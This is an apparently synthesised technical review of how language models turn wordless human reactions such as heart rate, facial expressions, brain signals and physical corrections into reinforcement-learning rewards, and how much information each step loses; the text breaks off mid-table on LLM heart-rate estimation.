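# Information lost when language models translate non-verbal human reactions into reward

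## From a person's reaction to a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains software by scoring what it does and adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The scores often come from people, and developers usually get them by asking. Some researchers instead record a wordless reaction (a frown, a faster pulse, a hand on the steering wheel) and have a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, turn the recording into a score or a written criticism. Reactions take no effort from the person and don't have to be requested, but they are much harder to interpret than answers.

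Suppose an automated car changes lanes sharply and the passenger's wristband registers a rising pulse. A language model receives the pulse readings and a description of the manoeuvre, and writes that the passenger disliked it. Further training then makes sharp lane changes a little rarer. *Optimizing Autonomous Driving for Safety* (Sun, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives both parts of this example, a rapid lane change that frightens the user and a heart rate that climbs during a manoeuvre. But the passenger has said nothing, and she may have been frightened, enjoyed the swerve, or just read a bad message on her phone.

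The car's *policy* is the part that chooses steering and speed, and it is what training changes. The *reward* is the number that training tries to increase. A hand-written rule for that number easily goes wrong: as Sun and colleagues point out, a car that earns points for avoiding collisions can still frighten its user. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting language models to people's wishes, replaces the rule with a *reward model*, a second model that learns to predict people's judgements. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out the typical recipe. Each training example holds a situation $x$, the option $y^+$ that a person preferred and the option $y^-$ that the person rejected. Developers then fit the reward model $r$ so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible under

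$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. From then on the reward model takes the person's place. The reason is mainly cost, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026): the reward should still reflect human preferences, but with as few questions to humans as possible.

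All of this assumes that someone answered a question. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a common distinction between explicit feedback, which a person gives consciously and a reward model can use directly, and implicit feedback, such as a facial expression, which needs processing first. In the lane-change case, a language model does this processing in the part of the pipeline called the *translation layer*.

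### The chain and its losses

The whole route runs

preference → signal → text → reward → policy,

where the signal is the recorded form of the reaction, such as a heart-rate series or video frames. Metz and colleagues formalise a similar sequence, in which a measurement becomes translated feedback, the feedback updates a reward model, and the reward model shapes the policy. They make the measurement depend on the state of the person (how tired, how well informed), of the interface and of the agent. The same preference can therefore leave different traces on different days.

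Some preferences produce no detectable facial reaction. Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, put 32 people in a moving simulator, filmed their faces and had them report comfort continuously with a knob. When the car drove in the more dynamic of two styles, a pedestrian crossing the road doubled the drop in comfort. Of the 24 people whose faces the software could analyse, 15 showed no detectable reaction to the critical event, and 8 of the other 9 showed an expression that the software classed as happy. Fear was never dominant. A language model working from those labels would have had no reaction to translate into reward for most of these passengers, and a misleading label for most of the rest.

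Even when a model reads a reaction well, putting that reading into text can add emotions the person did not show and lose the model's degree of confidence. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines models that take both images and words and rate the emotions in a face. One benchmark's prompt demands exactly 25 emotions per face, so a model that finds three has to invent 22. A written list also leaves out near misses. In one case, the model's probability of "yes" for elation was higher than its probability on 84% of the images, but the list could not show this.

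Next, the text has to be converted into a number. "The passenger seems startled, possibly by the horn" contains a doubt and an alternative cause, and a reward of −1 omits both. The reward also has to be assigned to the right action, since a pulse that peaks after the lane change may be a reaction to the braking before it.

In the last step, the reward model extends a limited set of labels to roads and manoeuvres that nobody reacted to, and the policy is trained towards whatever scores well there. If the labels in effect reward a calm pulse, a car that crawls behind a lorry for an hour may score highly.

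### What the language model writes

"Text" in the chain covers several products. For the same lane change, a translation layer might write any of these:

- A score for the moment, say 2 out of 10. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025) a language model rates each action of a simulated car from 0 to 10, and the training program adds the rescaled score to the ordinary driving reward. No human reaction goes in. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) has a score for each turn of a conversation, with a listener's reactions among the inputs.
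- A preference label: the gentle lane change beats the sharp one. This is the format that RLHF already uses, and the one Sun and colleagues have in mind.
- A change in *feature weights*, the numbers saying how much each measurable aspect of driving counts in the reward. The weight on sideways acceleration might go up. *QuickLAP* (2025) infers such changes from physical corrections combined with language.
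- Reward code, for instance a line that subtracts points whenever sideways acceleration passes a threshold. *LearningFlow* (2025) has language models write and revise executable reward functions for urban driving, again without a human reaction as input. *AED* (2025) traces the approach to Eureka, a system that refines its reward code against results on a human-designed measure of success, and to a successor, ICPL, that works from human preferences instead.
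- A written critique: the passenger looked startled; signal earlier and take longer over the move. A close relative appears in *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), where the prompt casts the model as a robot that approaches people to take their trash and has it complete a sentence about what a person's body language shows. That is an interpretation, without advice on what to change.

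These forms differ in how fully they specify the cause of the reaction. A score of 2 leaves the cause unspecified, while a new weight on sideways acceleration identifies one, and a line of code applies that cause to every later trip. A rise in pulse doesn't show which aspect of the manoeuvre caused it, so a language model that writes the more specific forms has to infer the cause from the description of the scene and its general knowledge of driving. Only the critique can include a word like "perhaps" to mark the cause as uncertain, but it still has to be converted before training can use it as a reward.

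### The proposal by Sun and colleagues

Sun and colleagues start from the problem that RLHF needs preferences, but nobody can give them frame by frame while a car is moving. They propose putting a pre-trained driving model in a simulator with human drivers and pedestrians, and using data from sensors on those people in place of stated preferences. A language model imitates additional road users, helps people use the simulator, and translates "physical and physiological data into preference formats".

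The simulator is CARLA, a widely used driving environment, with a steering wheel, pedals and a virtual-reality headset. A wristband, an eye tracker and a room camera record the person. The sampling rates are very uneven, as a lane change of three seconds makes clear:

| Signal | Samples per second | Samples in three seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze position | 125 | 375 |
| Blood volume pulse | 64 | 192 |
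| Vehicle motion and controls | about 60 | about 180 |
| Wrist acceleration | 32 | 96 |
| Skin conductance | 4 | 12 |
| Body temperature | 4 | 12 |
| Heart rate | 1 | 3 |

Heart rate, the signal in the main example, amounts to three numbers. Gaze, blood volume pulse and vehicle motion each amount to well over a hundred, so a prompt would probably have to summarise them.

For training they adopt an objective function from earlier work on text summarisation:

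$$\text{objective}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

Here $x$ is the input from all the sensors, on the car and on the person, and $y$ is the car's action. The reward model $r_\theta$ scores the action. The fraction compares the policy in training, $\pi_\phi^{RL}$, with the policy it started from, $\pi^{SFT}$. Its logarithm, averaged over the new policy's actions, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies differ. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly this difference is penalized. The penalty also limits the damage from a bad translation by keeping the policy near its starting point, but it cannot correct a wrong reward.

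The language model has to contribute through $r_\theta$. If a driver's heart rate "increases significantly during a particular maneuver", the model can interpret this as a negative preference, and it can interpret smooth and confident handling as a positive one. Sun and colleagues give no prompt for this interpretation and no formula for fitting $r_\theta$ to the resulting labels.

The paper does not test this either. In its demonstration, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are connected to the simulator, where the model overtakes a car in a human-like manner, guides a crashed car back from a building, and advises a human driver on speed and distance. None of these examples uses a pulse reading. The paper describes the work as preliminary, discusses its "theoretical feasibility", and leaves recruiting subjects and using data from streets in New York and New Jersey for later.

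A change in heart rate can be misread when it is turned into a reward. Beggiato, Hartwich and Krems (2018), in *Using Smartbands, Pupillometry and Body Motion to Detect Discomfort in Automated Driving*, had 40 people ride in a simulated car that closed in on a slower truck and braked only at a distance of nine metres. Participants pressed a lever when they felt uncomfortable. The researchers expected heart rate to rise during those periods, but it fell, possibly because the body was preparing to act. A rule that treated a faster pulse as dislike would have missed the discomfort, and if it also treated a slower pulse as contentment, it would have rewarded the late braking. Rewarding a particular lane change also depends on interpreting a person's reaction to that single event. Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022), in *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, found that heart rate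 on real roads did rise with strong braking and when the lane-departure system intervened, but a neural network could not identify individual risk events from the physiology of their 30 drivers.

### Earlier methods without a language model

Researchers were training systems on human reactions well before language models. One line of work grew out of Knox and Stone's TAMER framework, in which a person watches an agent and presses keys for good and bad behaviour. The agent spreads each press over the preceding moments to allow for human delay, learns to predict the presses, and picks the actions with the highest prediction. People tire of pressing keys, so researchers also tried using facial expressions. For *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues filmed 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum as they trained an agent to play a version of Super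 Mario, and kept the data of 498. Some were told that their expressions would count, though only the keys trained the agent. A neural network later predicted from two seconds of video whether a keypress had been positive or negative, where chance was about 50%. It was right 66% of the time for people who had only been told about the keys, and 78% for people who were also told to use their faces and could see rivals' scores.

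Li and colleagues then replayed the training with predicted presses in place of real ones. In three of the four groups, the result was only a little better than with random feedback. In the group where predictions were 78% accurate, it came closer to what perfect predictions of plus or minus would have achieved. Agents trained on the original, weighted feedback recovered from a slump in the middle of training, but agents trained on only its plus and minus signs did not. Li and colleagues suspect that the missing weights explain the difference. A preference label from a language model also leaves out the strength of the feedback.

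Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, studied reactions from people who were not trying to teach. Seventeen participants watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Participants' pay rose and fell with the taxi's earnings, which gave the researchers *ground truth*, an independent record of what each viewer had reason to want. Six of the authors first watched the faces, without knowing what the objects meant, and ranked the three objects by reward. They averaged 0.21 on Kendall's tau, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The best scored 0.57 and one scored below zero. The paper notes that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and that reactions come late or in anticipation.

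A neural network that mapped facial movements directly to reward classes performed better than chance on held-out episodes (p = 0.0024). In a small live trial, the taxi earned a better return than a random policy when guided by the facial reactions of 9 of 10 new viewers. The mapping also transferred to ranking a robot's attempts at sorting cans. Similar work now uses brain recordings, without translating them into text. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) converts electrical brain activity into a probability that the viewer noticed an error, and that probability into a reward. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) trains a driving agent on predicted brain responses, using data from 20 people.

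### What translation cannot add

The EMPATHIC network received neither the state of the game nor the taxi's action. Cui and colleagues left them out so that the mapping would work on other tasks. As a result, any accuracy beyond what the base rates of the rewards would give had to come from the face. A language model usually also gets context, such as the road scene, the transcript and the task, so it could judge a sharp lane change sensibly even if there were no passenger in the car.

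Information theory makes the difference exact. Let $P$ be what the passenger wanted on this occasion, $S$ the signal, $C$ the context and $T$ the text. The language model has no access to the passenger except through $S$ and $C$, so for a fixed signal and context the text no longer depends on $P$. The *data-processing inequality* then states

$$I(P;T\mid C) \le I(P;S\mid C).$$

Given the context, the text cannot carry more information about this person's preference than the signal did. The quantity $I(P;S\mid C)$ is the uncertainty about $P$ given only the context, minus the uncertainty given both the context and the signal. Uncertainty here is measured as entropy. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2017) explains entropy as the smallest average loss a player can achieve in a betting game, where the player must state probabilities in advance and loses more the lower the probability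 they gave to the actual outcome.

The proof takes two lines. Split the information that signal and text jointly carry about the preference in two ways:

$$I(P;S\mid C) + I(P;T\mid S,C) = I(P;T\mid C) + I(P;S\mid T,C).$$

The second term on the left is zero because the text adds no information about the preference once the signal is known. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. The two sides are equal only when the text keeps all the signal's information about the preference. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) draws the same conclusion for forecasting, where feature extraction or any other summary of the raw data cannot increase what one can predict from it. Any notes the model has on this passenger's earlier trips belong in $C$, and the bound still holds.

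A language model can still guess well. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of passengers dislike such lane changes. A model that knows this can write "dislike" every time and be right 70% of the time, against 50% for a coin flip. Its text carries no information about any individual passenger, because it never varies. Suppose the model also receives the passenger's pulse, which rises in 60% of those who dislike the manoeuvre and 40% of those who do not. The probability of dislike is then 78% after a rise and 61% without one. The best single guess is "dislike" either way, so a yes-or-no label discards the pulse's evidence, about 0.02 bits, and accuracy stays at 70%. A stated probability would have kept that evidence. The 30% who enjoyed the swerve are also labelled as disliking it, and a policy that trains on the labels learns what passengers are generally like.

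General knowledge can also help a model read the signal itself. The inequality concerns an observer with unlimited computing power, which no real model has. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines information by what a limited observer can extract, and on that definition computation can "create usable information". For example, decrypting an intercepted message makes it useful to people who could not read the cipher. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that transforming data can increase what an observer with limited computing power learns from it. A small reward model may therefore find a sentence such as "heart rate rose by twenty beats just after the lane change" more useful than 192 raw samples of the pulse wave. But decryption only works because the message already contains the information. If this passenger's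 pulse did not respond to the lane change, no processing of the pulse will recover whether she minded it.

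## What a reaction can tell before anything translates it

Translating a reaction cannot add information to it (the data-processing inequality), so any judgement of the translation has to start with how much information the reaction carried. If it carried little, the language model is not the cause of a wrong reward, and a better language model would not correct it.

Researchers in human-robot interaction have measured the information in people's reactions, mostly by testing whether a person's behaviour reveals that a robot has made an error. They use *direct decoders*, models that map a signal to a label without first converting it to text. If a decoder does well on a fair test, the signal must contain information about the label. A poor result is weaker evidence that the information is absent, because another decoder might find it. Detecting an error is also easier than inferring a reward,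 because it only requires determining whether an error occurred, while inferring a reward also requires estimating how strong a preference is and what it is about.

### Why most reactions can be false alarms

Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot makes an error in 10% of moments. People react visibly to 60% of the errors and also in 15% of the other moments, perhaps because a friend has made a joke. Out of 1,000 moments, 100 contain an error, and 60 of those get a reaction. The other 900 moments produce 135 reactions. So

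$$P(\text{error}\mid\text{reaction}) = \frac{60}{60+135} \approx 0.31.$$

Reactions are four times as common during errors as at other times, but more than two thirds of them occur when there is no error. Without a reaction, the probability of an error is 40/805, or about 0.05.

Knowing whether the person reacted reduces the uncertainty about whether a moment contains an error from 0.47 bits to about 0.40, a reduction of about a seventh. A pipeline that turned every reaction into a penalty would judge 82.5% of moments correctly, fewer than the 90% it would get right by never penalising anything. Reactions are still useful to a pipeline that works with the probability of an error, 0.31 after a reaction and 0.05 without one, instead of a yes or no. If a second person also reacted, independently of the first, that probability would rise from 0.31 to 0.64.

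For *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), Stiber, Khan and colleagues put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and filmed 39 interactions with 49 people. Coders found a reaction to 42 of the robot's 43 errors. People smiled at 60% of errors, but they also smiled outside errors in 62% of interactions. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because an interaction lasted more than five minutes and left plenty of time for a smile, but a smile is clearly a poor sign of an error. Grimaces never appeared outside errors, but they accompanied only 21% of them, so a detector that relied on grimaces would have missed about four errors in five.

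People also smiled at phones, passers-by and companions. Three of the seven returning participants reacted visibly when the robot got a step right that it had previously got wrong. In groups, one person's reaction set off others. Stiber and colleagues suggest giving more weight to reactions that several people share, but two people laughing at each other don't provide the independent evidence that the figure of 0.64 is based on.

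The first visible reaction came on average 18.8 seconds after a person could have recognised the error, with a standard deviation of 36.6 seconds. A program that assigned each reaction to the preceding two or three seconds would therefore often reward or penalise the wrong action.

### Mistakes that people notice without showing it

The coders in the hallway study knew when the errors happened and looked for reactions to them. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) had the users themselves identify mistakes. Forty participants each had six conversations with a robot that explained recipes. Its script included interruptions, irrelevant comments, and explanations that gave too much or too little information. After replying to each remark, participants pressed a button to indicate whether it had been a mistake or inappropriate. This produced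 2,600 short clips, 27.2% of them marked as containing a mistake.

The researchers trained several decoders on silent video of the participants' faces and tested them on people who were not in the training data. None did better than chance. The best reached an AUC of 0.48, while guessing yields 0.5. AUC is the probability that a decoder scores a randomly chosen clip with a mistake higher than a randomly chosen clip without one.

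Janssens and colleagues ran two checks to see whether the decoder was at fault or the faces showed too little to detect. First, they trained the same kind of decoder on 139 internet clips of people who looked either plainly confused or neutral, and it reached an AUC of 0.78. Only about 28 of those clips were used for testing, but the result suggests that the method can detect confusion when a face displays it. Second, they showed 20 of the conversation clips, without sound, to 17 people. These raters were right 56% of the time on average, and the best scored 70%, the same as answering "no mistake" for every clip. The raters agreed with one another no more than expected by chance.

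The researchers conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without visibly reacting. I find no strong reason to doubt this for their setting, though the setting probably made this more common.

Participants could complain by pressing a button, so they may not have needed to frown, and a bad recipe explanation had no consequences for them. The decoder was also limited by the automatic step that selected moments of facial movement, which found only 30 of the 49 that the researchers had marked by hand. But the human raters watched whole clips and did no better than the decoder.

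*ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on nearly 16 hours of conversation between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant. Two outside coders marked 414 system errors and 224 times when a user interrupted to correct the machine. The organisers supplied a baseline decoder and tested it on five people who were not in its training data. Its input included features of speech as well as of the face and head, so it had more information than wordless reactions alone would provide.

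Its AUC was 0.59 for system errors and 0.70 for user corrections. In a simulated live run, it detected 39.5% of the system errors with 163 false alarms, and 29.0% of the corrections with 97 false alarms. The organisers' F1 scores, which combine the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are right, imply that about one alarm in six was right for system errors and about one in twelve for corrections. Both rates are worse than in the invented example. Two teams beat the baseline. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (2026), the next edition, added the anticipation of errors. Three teams submitted valid models, and each beat a baseline in at least one track.

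The coders could apply the label for user corrections only if the user did something observable, so a user who noticed an error and kept quiet counts as having no complaint. The button in the recipe study could record those cases.

### Familiar people and strangers

Scores are much higher in studies that train and test a decoder on the same person. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) fitted people with a neckband whose two infrared cameras film the chin and cheeks from below. Participants watched 30 short videos of people failing, robots failing, or nothing going wrong, and the researchers labeled the reactions by the type of video. Across the 25 people analyzed, the decoder was right 65.8% of the time on people it had not trained on, where 58% of the frames were neutral. When the researchers trained it on 5% of one person's data and tested it on the rest, accuracy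 rose to 84.7%.

Some of that gain may not come from learning how the person reacts. The researchers drew the 5% at random from the same viewing session, and moments close together in a recording look alike. So a decoder can do well by matching a posture or a camera angle to a training example from a nearby moment.

This problem is more serious in Liu, Parreira and Ju (2025), *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions*. Twenty-six people talked to a robot that failed three times in a row, and the researchers trained a separate decoder for each person. The decoders distinguished frames before the first error from frames after it with 93.5% accuracy, and identified the stage (no error yet, or after the first, second or third) with 84.1% accuracy. But the label depends only on when the frame occurred, and the researchers shuffled the data before dividing it into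 training and test sets. If someone gradually slumped in their chair, a decoder could identify the stage from posture alone. A decoder trained on reactions to the first error reached 74% accuracy on reactions to later ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test on new people.

Wristband data show the same pattern. Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals*, recorded four drivers supervising a partly automated car on public highways and classified their awareness into four levels. Accuracy averaged 92.7% when the model was trained on the driver's own data and about 54% when that driver was left out of training. Each example covered 30 seconds and began 3 seconds after the previous one, so neighbouring examples shared 27 seconds of signal. The random split put many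 of these overlapping examples in both the training and test sets, which probably inflates the 92.7% figure. The 54% is still well above the 31% to 36% from always guessing a driver's most common level, so some of the pattern carries over between people.

| Study | What the decoder had to identify | Same person in training | New person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janssens and colleagues | Remark that the user marked as a mistake | not tested | AUC 0.48 |
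| Cao and colleagues | System error / user correction | not tested | AUC 0.59 / 0.70 |
| Parreira and colleagues | Reaction to a video of a failure | 84.7% | 65.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | Before or after the first error | 93.5% | not tested |
| Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues | One of four levels of awareness | 92.7% | 54% |

A language model that receives only the current signal and a description of the scene corresponds to the last column. To benefit from familiarity with the user, it would need examples of the user's past reactions and a record of what the user thought each time.

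### Brain responses as reward

People can keep a straight face, but they have less control over how their brain responds to a mistake. An *error-related potential* is a change in the brain's electrical activity when someone perceives an error, and electrodes on the scalp can record it. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, use a decoder that outputs $p_t$, the probability that an observer would perceive the robot's latest action as an error. They convert it into a reward and add it to the ordinary one:

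$$r_{\text{hf}}(t) = 0.5 - p_t, \qquad r_{\text{total}}(t) = r_{\text{env}}(t) + \alpha\, r_{\text{hf}}(t).$$

Here $r_{\text{env}}$ rewards success and penalises collisions, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the brain signal. The reward preserves the decoder's uncertainty because the human part depends on the decoded probability of an error. A probability of 0.5 changes nothing. A probability of 0.9 makes the human part −0.4, which a weight of 0.3 turns into a deduction of 0.12.

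This works only if the probability is right for the situation. Suppose a decoder correctly classifies 80% of errors and 80% of correct actions. If a tenth of actions are errors, then when the decoder reports an error, the probability that one occurred is 0.31, as in the earlier example, and the robot should receive a small positive reward of 0.19. If the decoder learned from recordings in which half the actions were errors, it would output 0.8 for the same response, and the robot would receive a reward of −0.3. The error rate in the training data can therefore determine whether an action earns a reward or a penalty.

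Kim, Shin and Jang tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to carry an object past obstacles:

| Weight $\alpha$ of the brain signal | Success rate | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

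A moderate weight appears to help and a large one to hurt, but the paper reports no significance test for these differences. The spreads are close to the largest possible for rates between 0 and 1, which means that most evaluations ended near complete success or complete failure. Kim and colleagues suggest that a weight of 0.5 amplifies the decoder's noise and makes the arm overcautious. The average number of collisions was lowest at that weight, which fits their explanation, and an arm that attempts less also gives an observer fewer errors to notice.

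In an earlier paper from the same group, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used $1 - p$ as the reward on a similar task, but a different weight worked best: 0.7, the highest they tried. Late in training, the success rate averaged 0.39 with the brain signal at its default weight of 0.1, compared with 0.00 with only the sparse task reward and 0.54 with a detailed hand-designed reward. Most of the decoders were between 70% and 90% accurate.

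In both studies, the brain signals came from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a real robot, not the simulated arm. The researchers replayed these recordings during training, but neither paper gives a rule for matching a recorded response to what the simulated arm had just done. If the responses were replayed in a fixed order regardless of what the arm did, they would carry no information about its actions, and the improvement would need another explanation. Repeating the training with shuffled recordings would help settle this.

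### What the timing of a correction reveals

Grabbing a robot or a steering wheel to correct it is also a wordless reaction, and it shows more than a frown does because it has a direction. It also has a starting time, which most methods for learning from corrections ignore. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) studied 3,585 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm as it placed blocks in coloured holes.

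They first trained a neural network to predict when people intervene, using seven features of the arm's motion, including its efficiency, its smoothness and whether it was heading straight for the goal. It predicted corrections better than a model that used only efficiency, the usual assumption in earlier work. Removing any single feature made only a modest difference, and removing the distance to the goal improved the predictions at several stages. People seem to intervene for a mixture of reasons, so it is risky for a translation layer to name one feature as the cause.

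The model can then run in reverse. Let $g$ be a possible goal, $\xi$ the arm's planned path and $t_c$ the moment when the person takes hold. If all goals are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(g \mid t_c, \xi) \propto P(t_c \mid g, \xi).$$

Suppose the arm is moving smoothly towards the red hole and the person grabs it halfway. She had little reason to step in if she wanted the block in the red hole, so the grab makes it more likely that she wanted another one. Wang and colleagues combined the timing of the correction with where the person gripped the arm and which way they first pushed it. The combination came closer to the true goals than timing or position alone when the data excluded corrections in the last tenth of the path. When those were included, adding timing made the estimate worse than position alone. Timing also added nothing once the correction was over, because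 people usually let go very close to the goal.

When people intervene also depends on what they expect of the robot. In earlier work with the same participants, Wang and colleagues found that people tended to step in sooner, sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. An early grab can therefore mean that the robot made a serious error or that the person held it to a high standard.

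### Arousal and liking

Psychologists often describe feelings by how activated a person is (*arousal*) and how pleasant the feeling is (*valence*). A reward needs to reflect valence, but pulse and skin conductance mainly reflect arousal. Sweat glands become more active during alarm, excitement and physical effort. Pulse is even harder to interpret, because some nerve signals speed up the heart and others slow it down.

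Studies of passengers have produced conflicting results about heart activity. *Defining, measuring, and modeling passenger's in-vehicle experience and acceptance of automated vehicles* (2023) reviews one experiment in which heart rate rose during a simulated automated ride, another in which it fell during discomfort, and a third that found no correlation between heart activity and the level of risk. The results conflict partly because the first experiment compared riding with resting, while the second, the truck experiment by Beggiato and colleagues, measured changes within a ride. A translation layer that receives "heart rate up by eight beats" therefore also needs the baseline.

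The car's movement is another source of confusion. *Motion Comfort Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) reports that both heart rate and skin conductance responded to acceleration and to jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Skin conductance predicted comfort and anxiety but had no significant correlation with trust. The car already logs its acceleration, so to the extent that a passenger's pulse merely follows acceleration, it gives a language model with access to the driving log no new information about her preference.

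*TRUCE-AV* (Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such signals predict what people report. Thirty-one participants sat through two automated drives of about 12 minutes in a stationary simulator and pressed a lever harder the less comfortable they felt. The best model used pulse, gaze direction and software estimates of facial emotion, and explained 17% of the variation in reported discomfort.

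The same study reports much higher accuracy for trust, 94% across ten levels, but that score may come largely from recognising nearby moments of the same drive. Participants gave only 17 trust ratings each, and the researchers filled in the values between them by interpolation. They then cut the recordings into ten-second windows starting a tenth of a second apart, so neighbouring windows were almost identical and usually had the same label. Bhalla and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the data in turn, and do not mention keeping each person's windows in the same fold. Simple linear models reached only 26% on the same task. Pulse contributed less to the trust predictions than gaze or facial emotion did.

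## Putting sensor readings, gestures and faces into words

A direct decoder takes a signal as it is, whereas a translation layer has to get the signal to a language model. Developers do this in two main ways. They can reduce the signal to *descriptors*, short texts or numbers such as "heart rate 84, face neutral", and put those in the prompt, as *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* does with a listener's behaviour. Or they can give pictures, sound or video to a model that accepts them and ask it what the person is doing.

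Much of the loss with descriptors happens before the language model runs, in ordinary code that anyone can inspect. If the model views the recording directly, the loss happens inside the model, and researchers can find it only by comparing the model's answers with what people saw in the same recording.

### From readings to descriptors

Suppose two passengers are in a car that brakes hard after 15 seconds. Anna's pulse stays at 84 beats per minute for 20 seconds. Ben's is 80 for the first 15 seconds and 96 for the last 5. Only Ben's pulse shows a response to the braking, but his average is the same as Anna's:

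$$\frac{15\times 80 + 5\times 96}{20} = 84.$$

A prompt that contains only "average heart rate 84" is the same for Ben and Anna. If half of all passengers respond like Ben and half like Anna, the recording carries one bit of information about which kind of passenger this is, and averaging removes it.

Making a descriptor usually takes four steps. *Windowing* cuts the recording into stretches, *averaging* replaces each stretch with one number, *thresholding* turns the number into a category, and *naming* gives the category a word. With a threshold of 90 for "elevated", the two passengers come out like this:

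| Processing | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| One reading per second | 84 throughout | 80 for 15 seconds, then 96 for 5 |
| Average over 20 seconds | 84 | 84 |
| Averages over 10 seconds | 84, 84 | 80, 88 |
| Labels from 10-second averages | normal, normal | normal, normal |
| Averages over 5 seconds | 84, 84, 84, 84 | 80, 80, 80, 96 |
| Labels from 5-second averages | normal four times | normal three times, then elevated |

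Ten-second windows preserve some of Ben's response, but the threshold then removes it. Five-second windows happen to fit this case exactly, but reactions can start at any time, and a window that started two seconds early would mix calm readings with fast ones.

Extra statistics help only partly. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the readings spread, distinguishes Anna (0) from Ben (about 6.9). But a third passenger whose pulse is 96 for the first five seconds and 80 for the rest has the same average, standard deviation and maximum as Ben, even though that passenger was calming down from something that happened before the braking. Only a descriptor that keeps the order of the readings can distinguish this passenger from Ben.

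Applying a threshold also discards how high the pulse was. Readings of 91 and 130 both become "elevated", while 89 and 91 get different labels. The label doesn't show how reliable the reading was, and a wristband is likely to slip during hard braking. A pulse of 84 may be high for someone who rests at 55 and ordinary for someone who rests at 80, so a fixed threshold treats differences in resting pulse as differences in reaction.

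Naming can do more damage than the other steps because it adds a claim. "Elevated heart rate" describes a measurement, but "stressed" interprets it, and that interpretation can be wrong, since heart rate fell during discomfort in the truck experiment by Beggiato and colleagues. A language model that receives only "stressed" has no record that the word came from a heart rate reading.

Combining several cues into one description loses further information. Suppose Ben smiles while his pulse jumps. A program that counts the smile as +1 and the pulse as −1 gets 0 and writes "neutral", as it would if nothing had happened. The description leaves out the conflict between the two cues, which might have been informative.

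For heart rate, most of this loss is avoidable, because all 20 readings easily fit in a prompt. A raw pulse wave sampled 64 times per second would produce 1,280 numbers over the same 20 seconds, and a language model may not be able to make sense of them.

### Language models reading physiological data

Feli, Azimi and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Powered Agent for Physiological Data Analysis*, distinguish three ways of giving such data to a language model: the raw numbers, features that another program has extracted, or a picture of the plotted curve. Raw numbers take up many tokens, the units in which a language model processes text. By their count, 16 minutes of pulse wave at 20 samples per second comes to over 130,000 tokens, more than the 128,000 that GPT-4 models accepted. That is about seven tokens per sample, so Ben's 1,280 samples would need fewer than 9,000. Length therefore isn't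 the main obstacle for single reactions.

Accuracy is a bigger concern. Feli and colleagues tested how well different systems estimated heart rate from a smartwatch's optical signal. They had 46 people wear the watch and a chest-mounted heart monitor for a day, and ran the test on 621 recordings of 15 minutes each from 12 of the participants. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could write and run their own analysis code. A third system used an older language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which called an established processing program instead of analysing the signal itself.

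| System | Mean error (beats per minute) | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.41 | 16.47 |
| GPT-4o | 8.93 | 14.57 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo with the processing program | 2.83 | 5.47 |

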